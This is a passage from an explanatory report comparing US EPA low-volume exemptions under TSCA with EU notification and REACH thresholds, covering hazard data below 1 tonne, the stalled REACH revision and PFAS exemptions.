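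Critics doubt that a short review with little public information can support such a strong finding. Kyla Bennett of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that criticizes EPA's speed in approving new chemicals, told Bloomberg Law that a chemical can be risky even if a company makes less than 10,000 kg a year. EPA's Office of Inspector General concluded in *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) that the division that reviews new chemicals "lacks assurance" that its process works as intended. That finding concerns the whole program, so it also weakens the claim that a PMN would be much safer.

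The practitioners are right about the legal test, and their argument is strongest for hazards that reviewers suspect. If reviewers think the catalyst might damage the liver, they can refuse the exemption without proving that it does. EPA acknowledged in 2024 that it can't add restrictions by order under the exemption, but it can refuse the exemption until the company writes those restrictions into its notice, which has much the same effect.

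The exemption offers less protection than a PMN against hazards that nobody suspects. If the catalyst is toxic but resembles a harmless substance, the reviewers may find that it "will not" present a risk as confidently as they would have found it "not likely" to. After a PMN, EPA could order tests, and its *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA* lists checking predictions of low risk as one purpose of such tests. EPA can't order them under the exemption, so the mistake may last until someone happens to discover it. The difference may be small for our catalyst, though, because EPA prioritizes high-exposure chemicals for this kind of testing and might not have ordered tests for 400 kg a year even after a PMN.

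### Notices received, granted and denied

EPA received 13,267 low-volume notices through June 21, 2016, the day before the TSCA amendments took effect, according to its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. It received about 400 to 500 a year in the early 2010s, and fewer after that. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* lists 2,648 from the amendments to August 1, 2025, including cases already pending in June 2016 and requests to modify earlier exemptions.

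EPA publishes outcomes only for all exemption types combined, but low-volume notices make up about 97 percent of applications. Between the amendments and August 2025, EPA completed 2,610 reviews. It granted 2,065 applications (79 percent) and denied 369 (14 percent), and companies withdrew 176 (7 percent).

EPA approved full notices about as often as exemptions. Of the 2,321 full notices completed in the same period, it allowed 79 percent to go ahead, more than half of them with restrictions. It blocked only 1 percent, and companies withdrew the rest. The higher denial rate for exemptions fits the practitioners' account, although a company denied an exemption can still file a PMN for the same substance.

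The yearly figures make it harder to say how strict the exemption is:

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Granted | Denied | Withdrawn | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 415 | 107 | 33 | 19% |
| 2018 | 249 | 5 | 13 | 2% |
| 2019 | 288 | 0 | 21 | 0% |
| 2020 | 227 | 2 | 12 | 1% |
| 2021 | 158 | 36 | 47 | 15% |
| 2022 | 156 | 119 | 29 | 39% |
| 2023 | 157 | 47 | 2 | 23% |
| 2024 | 164 | 15 | 11 | 8% |

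EPA denied none of the applications it completed in 2019 and 39 percent of those it completed in 2022, under the same legal test. EPA does not explain the change. The applications may have differed, or EPA may have decided a group of difficult cases in one year. The change of president in January 2021 may also have mattered, because officials use a lot of judgment in finding that a chemical "will not" present an unreasonable risk. Between 2018 and 2020, EPA denied 7 of 817 applications. If missing hazard data had led to denial then, as practitioners say it does now, nearly every applicant would have needed good data, a well-studied analog or a way to eliminate exposure.

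The approval rate rose again in 2025. EPA told Bloomberg Law that it had reviewed 106 low-volume applications in April and May and decided 80 percent of them, but it did not say how many it had granted. Bennett said that if EPA had granted them all, she would doubt that the approvals were protecting people. EPA's running totals only partly show how many it granted. Between its April 1 and August 1 counts, grants rose by 99, denials by 11 and withdrawals by 1, so EPA granted about nine in ten of the exemption applications it completed in those four months.

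## 1979 to 2006: Europe moves its threshold from 10 kilograms to 1 tonne

Two months after US companies began filing PMNs in July 1979, European governments agreed on their own system. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 79/831/EEC* (1979) required companies to notify a national authority at least 45 days before selling a new substance. The notification had to include results from a fixed set of tests, the "base set", which TSCA has never required. The rules took effect in September 1981 and exempted substances already on the market by then.

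This full notification began at 1 tonne a year, the same figure as in REACH today. Europe lowered its testing threshold to 10 kg in 1992 and later raised it back to 1 tonne. Under the 1979 rules, a company selling less than a tonne only had to tell the authorities the substance's identity, its quantity and what would go on the label, and obey any conditions they set. If the company did not yet know enough to label the substance properly, the label had to warn that it was "not yet fully tested".

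### Tests from 10 kilograms

*Council Directive 92/32/EEC* (1992) replaced that announcement with tiers of tests that began at 10 kg a year. A company moved up a tier when its annual sales or its total sales since launch reached a set figure. Governments had until October 1993 to apply the directive.

| Annual sales | Or total sales since launch | Main tests added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | None | Flammability, toxicity of a single dose |
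| 100 kg | 500 kg | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, biodegradation |
| 1 tonne | 5 tonnes | The rest of the base set: repeated doses for 28 days, a second mutation test, toxicity to fish, water fleas and algae |
| 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes | Longer-term tests, such as fertility, if the authority asked |
| 100 tonnes | 500 tonnes | The same longer-term tests, unless the company could justify leaving one out |
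| 1,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes | Chronic toxicity and cancer studies |

Below 10 kg, each country could set conditions, but could ask only for the substance's identity and information on its production, uses and handling.

The catalyst company in the US example planned to sell 400 kg a year and had paid for one safety test, for skin irritation. In Europe in the mid-1990s, it would also have needed tests for acute poisoning, eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria and biodegradation. Its total sales would have reached 5 tonnes midway through the thirteenth year, which would have required the full base set of tests.

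Running totals suit persistent substances, because what a company sold in earlier years may still be in the environment. REACH does not use them for registration, so a company can sell 900 kg a year indefinitely without registering. Under the 1992 directive, authorities also added together all imports from the same foreign manufacturer when deciding whether further tests were due. REACH counts each importer separately.

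A national authority had to assess the risks of every substance notified under these rules, even at 10 kg, and could request higher-tier tests early. If it did not object, the company could start selling after 30 days, or 60 days for a full notification. Europe required both test data and a regulator's assessment at these small quantities for more than a decade, until registration under REACH replaced this system.

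### Why the Commission wanted a higher threshold

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, argued for change in a 2001 White Paper, *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy*. Its main complaint was about old substances, the 100,106 that companies had reported as being on the market in 1981. These still made up more than 99 percent of the volume sold. The authorities had chosen about 140 of them for a full risk assessment and finished only a few. Before they could order a test on an old substance, they had to show that it might present a serious risk, which was almost impossible without test results.

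About 2,700 new substances had gone through notification over the same twenty years. A manufacturer that needed a solvent could buy an old one that nobody had tested, or develop a new one and pay for the tests. The Commission concluded that the notification system had hindered innovation, including the development of safer chemicals. *European chemicals regulation and its effect on innovation* (2002), a research paper on the White Paper, also reported that comparisons with other industrialized countries suggested the system discouraged innovation. Erkki Liikanen, the commissioner responsible for industry, made the same argument for the 1-tonne threshold in 2003, according to *Revision of EU chemical legislation set to boost innovation, says Liikanen*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service.

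The numbers are at least consistent with this. Europe gained fewer than 150 notified substances a year, while GAO put the US figure at about 700. The two counts aren't directly comparable, partly because Europe exempted most polymers. They also don't establish that the 10 kg threshold was the cause. It had applied for only about seven years when the White Paper appeared, whereas old substances had had an advantage since 1981.

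The Commission's other reason was cost. It estimated that the base set of tests cost about €85,000 per substance. In the first year, that is €85 per kilogram for a company selling 1 tonne, and 85 cents per kilogram for a company selling 100 tonnes. The White Paper argued that sales of low-volume substances could not pay for extensive testing. Testing some 30,000 old substances would cost an estimated €2.1 billion by 2012, and the Commission wanted to concentrate money and staff on "the most relevant chemicals". Higher thresholds would also reduce animal testing.

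The Commission's argument for the higher threshold was about priorities and did not depend on showing that small-volume substances were safe. EPA had argued similarly in 1995 that lighter review of small volumes would free staff for riskier chemicals. The Commission regarded the testing of new substances as a success, and reported that about 70 percent of them had turned out to be dangerous in some way, under a broad legal definition that included irritants and flammable liquids. Its argument was reasonable, since most of the untested volume was in old substances, but raising the threshold meant that regulators would know less about new substances made in small volumes.

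The White Paper tried to limit that loss by proposing that companies still generate "the necessary safety data" below 1 tonne and keep it available for inspectors. REACH's registration rules impose no such duty below 1 tonne. A later draft of the law included a general duty of care, but companies feared unlimited liability claims, and the Commission replaced the duty with a statement of principles.

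### The bargaining over small quantities

In October 2001 the European Parliament's environment committee adopted a report by Inger Schörling, a Swedish Green member, which asked companies to register even substances below 1 tonne by 2012. Most would go through a simplified procedure, but any that raised concern in a screening before 2008 would need full registration (European Parliament, *Human health, environment, sustainable development*, 2001). The full Parliament approved the report a month later by 242 votes to 196. But it rejected the register for substances below 1 tonne and asked the Commission to spare small businesses excessive red tape, according to its summary of the vote (2001).

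Greenpeace International welcomed a single system for old and new chemicals but expected the White Paper's plan to fall short of the high level of protection that the EU treaty requires.

After 2001 the debate shifted to substances just above the threshold. The Commission estimated that about 20,000 of the 30,000 old substances sold above 1 tonne were in the 1–10 tonne range, so the requirements for that range would determine how much anyone learned about two-thirds of them. The White Paper had proposed requiring basic toxicity data for these substances, mostly from tests that do not use live animals.

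The Commission published a draft law in May 2003 and received more than 6,000 responses, 42 percent of them from industry. Companies, some member states and many trading partners objected to the costs, especially for low volumes. The Commission reduced the tests for 1–10 tonnes and removed the requirement for a chemical safety report, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003), republished by EU Monitor. IEEP (2023), an environmental policy institute, describes the changes between the White Paper and the proposal as aimed mainly at reducing the burden.

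Animal-welfare campaigners wanted less animal testing, but the Commission's scientific committee on toxicity warned that the planned animal tests would not yield enough information to avoid risks, and called for more. The Commission did not add any, citing strong public pressure to limit animal testing, and encouraged companies to use computer predictions instead.

The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) explains why it focused its concessions on 1–10 tonnes. Studies for German and French industry groups predicted that companies would withdraw many substances rather than pay to register them, leaving customers such as textile and electronics makers to find replacements. The Commission expected far fewer withdrawals, but agreed that the risk of withdrawal was greatest where a company had only a few tonnes over which to spread the cost. After the cuts, registration and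 testing cost about as much per tonne in the 1–10 tonne band as in the 10–100 tonne band. The Commission noted that the dyes and finishing agents the textile industry most feared losing were often made in amounts below 10 tonnes.

Tying test requirements to what a maker can afford has an obvious weakness, because a dye can cause an allergy whether or not its maker can pay for the test. The Commission argued in defense that withdrawing a substance also has drawbacks, since the mixtures that contained it would have to be reformulated or replaced, and some of the new ones might work less well.

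The final compromise cut the requirements again, but only for old substances. New substances at 1–10 tonnes would still need the full basic data set. For old ones, a company would need the toxicity data only if there were signs of a serious hazard, or of a lesser hazard combined with widespread use. Parliament backed the compromise in its first vote on the law in November 2005, and governments in the Council reached a similar agreement the following month. Parliament and the Council adopted REACH on this basis in December 2006.

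### What companies owe today

REACH relaxed the rules for new substances in small quantities. A company can now sell 400 kg of the catalyst without any of the tests it would have needed in 1995. At 5 tonnes, the company no longer needs the 28-day study or the fish test, which REACH requires only from 10 tonnes. The exemption for development work now lasts five years instead of one.

REACH raised the threshold for new substances but added requirements for old ones. A company selling 5 tonnes a year of a substance from before 1981 previously had no standard data to file, and now it must register. Most of the 100,106 substances on the 1981 list still needed no registration, because only about 30,000 were on sale at more than 1 tonne a year when the Commission counted them. Some of the rest had presumably left the market.

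Article 12 of the European Union's regulation sets out the data due at each tonnage:

| Quantity per company per year | Data on the substance's properties | Assessment of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 tonne | No registration | None |
| 1–10 tonnes, new substance | All of Annex VII | Basic information on exposure |
| 1–10 tonnes, old substance that meets an Annex III criterion | All of Annex VII | Basic information on exposure |
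| 1–10 tonnes, any other old substance | Physical and chemical data from Annex VII, plus any other relevant data the company has | Basic information on exposure |
| 10 tonnes or more | Annexes VII and VIII, with proposals for further tests from 100 and 1,000 tonnes | Chemical safety report |

Annex VII covers physical properties such as melting point and flammability, and basic hazards: acute poisoning by mouth, skin and eye damage, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, harm to water fleas and algae, and whether the substance breaks down readily. A company can omit some tests with a good reason. For example, it need not test for eye irritation if the substance burns the skin. The list includes no study of repeated doses, so a substance that slowly damages the liver could pass every test.

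From 10 tonnes, the company must also write a chemical safety report, which formally assesses the substance's hazards, including whether it is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), and explains how users can control the risks. Under the 1992 rules, companies tested biodegradability from 100 kg, which at least gave an early warning of persistence.

### How Annex III works

Annex III sets two criteria for which old substances at 1–10 tonnes need the full data set (original wording in REACH Online's *Annex III*). A substance meets the first if predictions or other evidence suggest that it probably causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or that it is either persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic or very persistent and very bioaccumulative. It meets the second if it is probably hazardous to health or the environment in some other way and has widespread uses, particularly in consumer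 products.

In one example from ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017), a company that makes an ingredient for a hobby glue searches ECHA's databases, experimental results and computer predictions and finds no sign of a hazard. The ingredient reaches consumers, which meets only half of the second criterion, so the company can leave out the toxicity tests. In another example, a company's experience or a comparison with another substance suggests that an ingredient in a consumer article may be hazardous, so the company must supply everything in Annex VII.

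The company makes this judgment itself and must record its reasoning in the dossier. ECHA publishes an inventory of substances with warning signs, and a company needs contrary evidence to disregard one of these signs. Even so, a lack of warning signs counts as a reason not to test, and a substance that nobody has studied may show very few. Companies do have one incentive to file the full data set at 1–10 tonnes, because those that do pay no registration fee.

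Under Annex III, as at EPA, predictions determine where testing is needed, but the company makes them. New substances can't use this route, and ECHA's 2021 guidance still explains when existing substances can, although the last deadline for registering them passed in 2018.

### Duties that apply at any quantity

Several EU rules have no minimum tonnage, and below 1 tonne they are the only general protection. They work well for known hazards. Suppose the catalyst company sells its 400 kg a year in the EU today, and its only safety test found no skin irritation.

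The company must first decide whether to classify the catalyst as hazardous, and label it accordingly. These duties come from a separate regulation on classification, labelling and packaging, which fully replaced the older directives in 2015, according to IEEP's *Classification, labelling and packaging of chemical substances and mixtures* (2022). The company must test for physical dangers such as flammability if it lacks adequate data, but for health and environmental hazards it can rely on existing information. If that information is one negative skin test, the company may have nothing to put on the label. If the catalyst contained cadmium, the company might have to label it even without any tests, because the EU classifies most cadmium compounds as a group.

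If the company classifies the catalyst as hazardous, it must notify ECHA for its public inventory of classifications, even for a few kilograms. The notification gives the substance's identity and hazards but not the quantity sold. If the company finds no hazard, it does not have to notify, and ECHA may never learn that the catalyst exists. Under the 1979 rules, by contrast, every company selling less than a tonne had to announce its substance and the amount.

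The same gap affects safety data sheets, which tell industrial and professional users how to handle a substance. A supplier must provide one for a hazardous substance or a PBT at any volume. But a supplier that does not know the catalyst damages the liver does not have to provide a sheet, and any sheet it chose to write would omit the danger.

Authorisation is stricter, because companies need permission for each use of a substance on the EU's authorisation list, with no general minimum quantity. To add a substance to the list, authorities need evidence that it is of very high concern, for example because it causes cancer or is a PBT. Much of that evidence comes from registration data, and authorities can also require companies that have registered a substance to test it further. For a substance below 1 tonne, they may have neither the data nor a registered company that they can require to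 do the tests.

The EU can also restrict or ban any substance, in any amount, if it presents an unacceptable risk. The Commission called this power a "safety net" for the whole system. But the authority proposing a restriction must demonstrate the risk. For an untested substance, this recreates the problem the 2001 White Paper described for old chemicals.

Authorities can partly avoid the problem by restricting a whole chemical family. The EU has done this with some PFAS, including substances that break down into the harmful ones, so that it does not need to test every member separately. Such a ban would apply to a company selling 50 kg a year, but inspectors might struggle to find that company because it may never have had to tell ECHA what it sells.

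## What is known about hazardous substances below the EU data thresholds

Nobody knows how many substances companies sell in the EU at less than 1 tonne a year, or how many of those are hazardous, because companies do not have to register them. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) considered whether to require risk assessments for more low-volume substances, but excluded those below 1 tonne from the start. The Commission reasoned that assessing them would not be useful because the law requires no data on which to base an assessment.

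Some companies without a registration sell enough to need one. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, describes an enforcement project in which inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked a legally required registration. The project was targeted, so the share among all imports may differ. An inspector who finds an unregistered substance in a paint can't tell from the register whether the importer brings in 900 kg a year legally or 50 tonnes illegally.

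The available evidence is therefore mostly about other substances, either new ones that companies had to test before REACH or ones that companies have registered just above the threshold, at 1–10 tonnes.

### Tests of new substances before REACH

The best available figure comes from the European Commission's White Paper, which found that about 70 percent of notified new substances were dangerous in some way. Lists of hazardous chemicals usually start with those that have already caused trouble, which can make chemicals in general look worse than they are. The 70 percent figure avoids this bias because companies had to test notified substances whether or not anyone suspected harm.

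The figure combines substances sold in all quantities, so it does not give a separate rate for those below 1 tonne. Companies selling less than a tonne had to run fewer tests, if any. The figure also counts a flammable liquid the same as a carcinogen.

Since quantity does not change a substance's toxicity, there is no obvious reason for the rate of hazardous substances to be much lower below 1 tonne. But the mix of products may differ, and if companies make catalysts and other reactive chemicals in smaller amounts than solvents, the rate could be higher for small volumes.

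Probably far fewer than 70 percent of notified substances had the most serious hazards, but the evidence is thin. REACH treats the old notifications as registrations (ECHA 2012), so later counts include them. At the end of 2019, 14 former notified substances in the 1–10 tonne band were known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm (CMRs). The Commission's review does not give the total number of notified substances in that band, so we cannot calculate a rate from these 14.

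### What companies have registered at 1–10 tonnes

ECHA's database held 9,520 substances registered at 1–10 tonnes at the end of 2019. Some companies sold more than 10 tonnes of the same substance and had registered it in a higher band too. The European Commission counted the CMRs in each group:

| Substances with the full basic data set | Number | Known or presumed CMRs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
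| Registered only at 1–10 tonnes | 5,744 | 85 | 1.5% |
| Also registered above 10 tonnes | 3,520 | 209 | 5.9% |

The 85 CMRs in the first group are best read as a minimum, so they do not show that the group is four times safer. Companies must run more tests from 10 tonnes, which gives them more chances to find a CMR. A company selling 5 tonnes does not have to test for cancer or reproductive harm, so it will usually learn that its substance damages fertility only if someone has already studied it. Authorities had also examined many of the higher-volume CMRs themselves, and had agreed an EU-wide classification for 130 of them.

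The remaining 256 substances had only physical and chemical data. For these, companies had used Annex III, which lets them leave out toxicity tests for an old substance that shows no warning signs. Companies used this rule for fewer than 3 percent of the substances in the band, although the lawmakers who adopted it in 2006 presumably expected it to matter. One reason may be that companies paid no registration fee if they filed the full data set. Others could share data with companies in higher bands, and former notified substances had usually been tested already.

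Even when a substance is registered, the data on it may be inadequate. According to the European Commission's *Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability* (2020), only a third of registration dossiers fully complied with the information requirements. That figure covers all tonnage bands, so the compliance rate in the lowest band could be higher or lower.

Persistence is a bigger gap, because companies did not have to assess whether any of the 5,744 substances were PBTs. To estimate the cost of such assessments, the Commission assumed, at ECHA's suggestion, that a first screening would flag 2.7 percent of substances. It also used an older estimate that about a fifth of substances with potential PBT characteristics are PBTs. On these assumptions, about 155 of the 5,744 substances would be flagged and about 31 would be PBTs.

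A British screening found a similar share at higher volumes. *Environmental prioritisation of low production volume substances under REACH* (Brooke and Burns, 2010) screened 7,829 substances that individual companies had supplied at 10–1,000 tonnes a year in the early 1990s. Brooke and Burns compared the list with existing hazard databases, then used computer predictions to remove chemicals that did not seem to fit the criteria for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances. This left 184 candidates, or 2.4 percent, of which 103 were a high priority because they also seemed to have widespread uses.

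None of the 184 was a confirmed PBT. Brooke and Burns did not ask companies for their own data, and they left out inorganic and complex substances, for which the predictions did not work. The similarity between 2.4 and 2.7 percent is weaker support than it looks, because quick screenings depend heavily on predictions and the same errors could affect both figures.

### What more tests would find

The Commission ordered several studies of whether companies should supply more data at 1–10 tonnes. In the third, from 2017, the consultancy Risk & Policy Analysts (RPA) estimated how many hazardous substances different sets of tests would identify. The final registration deadline was still a year away, so RPA had few real dossiers. It instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which generated virtual substances by repeated random sampling.

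*Avis relatif à l'Etude d'Impact des modifications des Annexes du Règlement REACH* (2017), by France's health and safety agency, Anses, critiques that study and reproduces RPA's estimates for the existing rules and five stricter options. The table compares the existing rules with two of these options. The first would require every company to supply the basic data set, a fish test and a PBT assessment. The second would add another mutation test, a repeated-dose study, and tests of acute toxicity through the skin and lungs.

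| Hazard | Expected in the band | Found under existing rules | Found with basic data for all, fish test and PBT assessment | Found with the further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMR | 740 | 209 | 385 | 674 |
| Skin allergy | 3,885 | 1,534 | 3,885 | 3,885 |
| Organ damage from repeated doses | 210 | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| PBT, or very persistent and very bioaccumulative | 74 | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| Extra cost | | | €494 million | €1,230 million |

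In RPA's model, testing under the existing rules identifies only 39 percent of the substances that cause skin allergies, while the basic tests identify all of them if every company runs them. RPA must therefore have expected many companies to use Annex III. Since few did, the real dossiers should be closer to the middle option for allergies and CMRs, and abolishing Annex III now would add little.

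The basic tests would still miss nearly half of the CMRs in the model. The 740 include only substances that mutation tests, including tests on live animals, could reveal. Substances that harm fertility or cause cancer by means other than mutation would add to that number, and none of the five options required a test for either effect.

RPA estimated that the benefits of each option would be about 100 to 1,400 times its cost. There is some reason to doubt ratios this large. The cheapest option, at €24 million, would keep Annex III and add only the fish test and the PBT assessment. It would identify no more CMRs or skin allergens than the existing rules, so its estimated benefit of €33 billion must come almost entirely from protecting the environment. That benefit is about €19 million for each substance on which the option would provide new information, which seems high for products that companies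 sell a few tonnes at a time.

Anses thought that RPA had, if anything, understated the benefits, because it counted only illnesses among workers and, for long-term toxicity, only kidney disease. Anses also considered the costs too high, partly because RPA assumed that customers could never directly replace a withdrawn substance with another. RPA also assumed perfect compliance, which Anses listed only as a reason the costs were too high. That assumption would inflate the benefits as well, and it is a big one, given that two-thirds of dossiers fall short of the existing requirements. Anses could not check the estimates in detail because it had no access to the raw data or the model.

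Anses suggested comparing the options by the cost of identifying a hazardous substance. It converted milder hazards into "CMR equivalents" using weights it acknowledged were arbitrary. By this measure, the most demanding option would cost €224,000 per equivalent, compared with €109,000 to €273,000 for existing registrations. Anses argued that if society accepts the existing cost, it should accept this one too.

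But the average makes the most demanding option look better than it is. Moving to it from the middle option would cost another €736 million and find about 2,500 more equivalents, or roughly €293,000 each, which is above the top of the range Anses used for existing registrations. On these figures, the case is strongest for the cheapest option, at €39,000 per equivalent, and weakens with each further set of tests.

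### The proposal for known CMRs

In 2020 the European Commission made the narrower recommendation that companies registering a CMR at 1–10 tonnes should have to write a chemical safety report, which includes advice on controlling risks. REACH otherwise requires this report only from 10 tonnes.

The Commission estimated the cost for all 294 CMRs at just under €5 million, or about €17,000 per substance. Preventing two premature deaths or 13 cases of cancer would justify that cost, but the review did not estimate how many cases the reports would prevent. The Commission also expected the reports to save work. Employers who use a CMR must already assess the danger to their workers, often with only general advice from the supplier. The Commission put the cost of this assessment at €1,500 or more for each customer and use, and calculated that the reports would pay for themselves if they saved each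 customer €1,261.

Cost had been the main reason for delay. A 2018 Commission review had concluded that additional requirements should wait for a check on whether companies, especially small ones, could afford them. The CMR reports looked affordable, since about 82 percent of the 929 affected companies were large and half would pay €1,050 or less. The Commission could not rule out that some companies would withdraw a substance, particularly where one company had to pay the whole cost.

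The proposal would improve the handling of known CMRs but do little to find new ones, because companies could base the report on toxicity data they already had. RPA's options would have found more, but at a much higher cost and with more animal testing. The fish test uses live animals, and a positive result in a laboratory mutation test can lead to a further test in animals. Anses noted that RPA had not said how far companies could rely on existing data instead of new tests on vertebrates.

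### Known hazards without a registration

Companies must notify ECHA of hazardous substances in any quantity, so its classification inventory can contain substances that nobody has registered. After the first registration deadline in 2010, ECHA compared the EU's official list of CMRs with both its registrations and the inventory. About 40 percent of the listed CMRs appeared in neither. ECHA suggested that some of these were very rare and unlikely to be on the market, and that companies had replaced others with less hazardous substances.

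ECHA combined registrations and notifications, so the 60 percent figure does not measure how many CMRs companies were selling only below 1 tonne. ECHA said that the comparison did not give a full picture of the CMRs in use. Counting the unregistered substances in the inventory would give only a rough upper limit for known hazards. Notifications do not state quantities, and a substance may be unregistered because another exemption applies or a company has broken the law.

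Small amounts of a substance can matter, as with nanomaterials, whose particles have a very large surface area for their weight. But harm from a substance sold in small amounts would be hard to trace. Suppose a substance in a floor coating slowly damages the livers of the people who apply it. A doctor would have to suspect the coating, a chemist would have to identify the ingredient, and an investigator would have to find out how much each supplier sold.

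Even then, it might be unclear whether the case counts as harm below the threshold, because several importers, each bringing in less than 1 tonne, might have supplied the substance. Skin allergies are easier to trace than cancers or liver disease because they appear soon after contact and doctors can test for the cause. Cancers and liver disease may take decades to appear and have many other causes. A few documented cases would prove that such harm happens but not how often, and an absence of cases would be weak evidence that these substances are safe.

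### The end of the REACH revision

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in its October 2020 strategy, which its review of low-volume CMRs accompanied. The Council of the European Union lists better dossiers and better identification of the most hazardous substances among the revision's aims. The Commission postponed its proposal several times. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission completed a first version in September 2025, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected it on September 26.

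In October 2025, EU heads of government were still calling for a revision, by then to make the chemical industry more competitive. On April 27, 2026, Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose one, arguing that companies needed legal certainty. The Council's paper from June gives similar reasons, citing high energy costs, foreign competition and companies' repeated requests for stable rules.

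The Commission now plans to adapt REACH through comitology, which lets it change technical details without a new law if a committee of national officials approves. The Council's paper suggests updating the data companies must register, to cover hazard classes the EU has recently added to its classification rules. The campaign groups EEB and HEAL (2026) wrote to two commissioners in June asking for other measures to protect people from the most harmful chemicals while the full reform was stalled.

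As of September 2026, it was unclear which changes the Commission would make (Lorusso 2026, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*). One candidate is an extra safety margin for people's exposure to many chemicals at once. This would probably do little about substances below 10 tonnes, because companies would apply it in their chemical safety assessments, which start at 10 tonnes.

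Comitology can change the annexes of REACH but not its main text. The Commission could therefore still add a fish test or another mutation test to the basic data set for the lowest band. Requiring safety reports for CMRs at 1–10 tonnes would be less expensive, at €5 million, and the Commission called the idea "highly recommendable" in 2020. But its own review says this would mean amending Article 14, which takes a new law, so the proposal cannot go ahead for now. The 1-tonne threshold for registration is also in the main text and will stay unless the Commission proposes a new law.

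## How about 600 PFAS received US low-volume exemptions

About 600 PFAS had low-volume exemptions in force in July 2021, according to EPA (2021). Critics of the exemption often cite this number, but it is a count of permissions, and a company may hold one for a substance that it makes in tiny amounts or no longer makes.

### The long-chain PFAS

EPA was granting exemptions to PFAS almost from the beginning. EPA's web page *PFAS Low Volume Exemption Stewardship Program* lists 58 PFAS exemptions that companies have given up. One has a case number from 1986, the year after the first rule.

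The best-known PFAS are PFOA and PFOS, which have long chains of fluorinated carbon atoms. *Petition to the United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Novak, Youhana and Joglekar, 2021) describes how manufacturers moved to shorter chains as concern grew about the toxicity of the long ones and their uptake by living things. The three work for Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and wrote the petition for 15 organizations.

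In 2016 EPA asked companies to give up the 82 exemptions they still held for long-chain PFAS. The companies withdrew more than half, leaving at most 40. Most of the PFAS exemptions that remained in 2021 were for shorter chains.

EPA took a stricter view of PFAS under the polymer exemption. In 2010 it barred certain PFAS polymers from that exemption because they might break down into smaller PFAS that would persist and might be highly toxic, so it could no longer find that the polymers "will not present an unreasonable risk". EPA also rejected a proposal to bar only polymers with chains of more than four carbons, because it had too little evidence to say that any length was safe.

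The same legal test applies to low-volume exemptions, yet EPA kept granting them for PFAS. From 2006 to June 2016, companies filed 328 low-volume applications for PFAS and EPA granted 272 of them, or 83 percent. Novak and colleagues take these figures from a letter EPA sent to Representative Paul Tonko in 2019. Granting them did not strictly contradict EPA's position on the polymer exemption, because that exemption rested on a single finding for a whole group of chemicals, whereas reviewers looked at low-volume applications individually.

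### The 2020 search of ChemView

Until 2020, outsiders could hardly tell which exempted chemicals were PFAS, because EPA's public table gave a case number and a status for each application but no chemical name. In April 2020, EPA began posting the applications themselves on ChemView, its online database of chemical information, and a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund went through them that July.

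In *Greasing the skids*, Denison found 31 exemption applications for chemicals with "fluor" in their names, 24 of which were for PFAS. EPA had granted 15 of the 24 and was ready to grant another once the applicant took a further step. It had conditionally denied six, declared one invalid, and not posted a decision on the last. A conditional denial usually meant that the company had to offer some additional control. EPA had issued 43 conditional denials for chemicals of all kinds, and it eventually granted 37 of those applications. Over the same months, it posted only one full notice for a PFAS.

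The search probably missed some PFAS, because a company that keeps its chemical's identity confidential may use the broader term "halo" instead of "fluor" in the public name. Ellis and Liskow (2022) later noted in *The Case of the Missing PFAS* that EPA's public list of PFAS exemptions had 488 entries, although the agency said there were over 600. EPA told them it had left out chemicals whose public names did not contain "fluor", because listing those chemicals as PFAS would reveal confidential information.

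Denison also thought PFAS approvals were speeding up, but the data do not really show this. ChemView held 274 exemption applications by then, more than the 241 that EPA completed in all of fiscal year 2020, so EPA may have been posting a backlog.

### When EPA granted the exemptions

At a House hearing in January 2026, Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, criticized a bill that would loosen TSCA. In *Testimony before the House Energy & Commerce Subcommittee on Environment* (Woodruff 2026), she said that EPA had approved over 4,000 new chemicals since 2016, and that its approvals included low-volume exemptions for over 600 PFAS. She did not say when EPA granted the exemptions, but Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), in *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, reported her as saying that it had granted them since the 2016 amendments.

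Most of them are probably older. EPA has not published a breakdown by year, but a rough one is possible:

- **2006 to June 2016:** EPA granted 272.
- **After June 2016:** EPA granted about 1,300 exemptions of all kinds in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. PFAS made up 24 of the 274 applications on ChemView in 2020, or 9 percent. If they made up the same share of grants throughout, EPA granted about 120.
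- **Before 2006:** That leaves at least 200 of the 600.

The estimate for the later years depends on a few months of postings, so it could easily be off by half. Even so, all 600 could date from those five years only if PFAS made up nearly half of the exemptions granted then. The case numbers of the 58 exemptions that companies gave up also suggest earlier dates, since all but one are from 1986 to 2013. However, companies are presumably more willing to give up old products than new ones.

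If most of the exemptions predate the amendments, they are better evidence of how the old law worked than of how the present one does. Before 2016, EPA did not have to consider whether a substance posed an unreasonable risk to groups such as infants, pregnant women and workers. Reviewers in the 1990s also had much less evidence about PFAS than reviewers have today.

### How a PFAS could pass the test

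Suppose a company applied in 2005 to make a short-chain PFAS for a water-repellent coating. The company had no long-term toxicity studies, and EPA had 30 days to decide.

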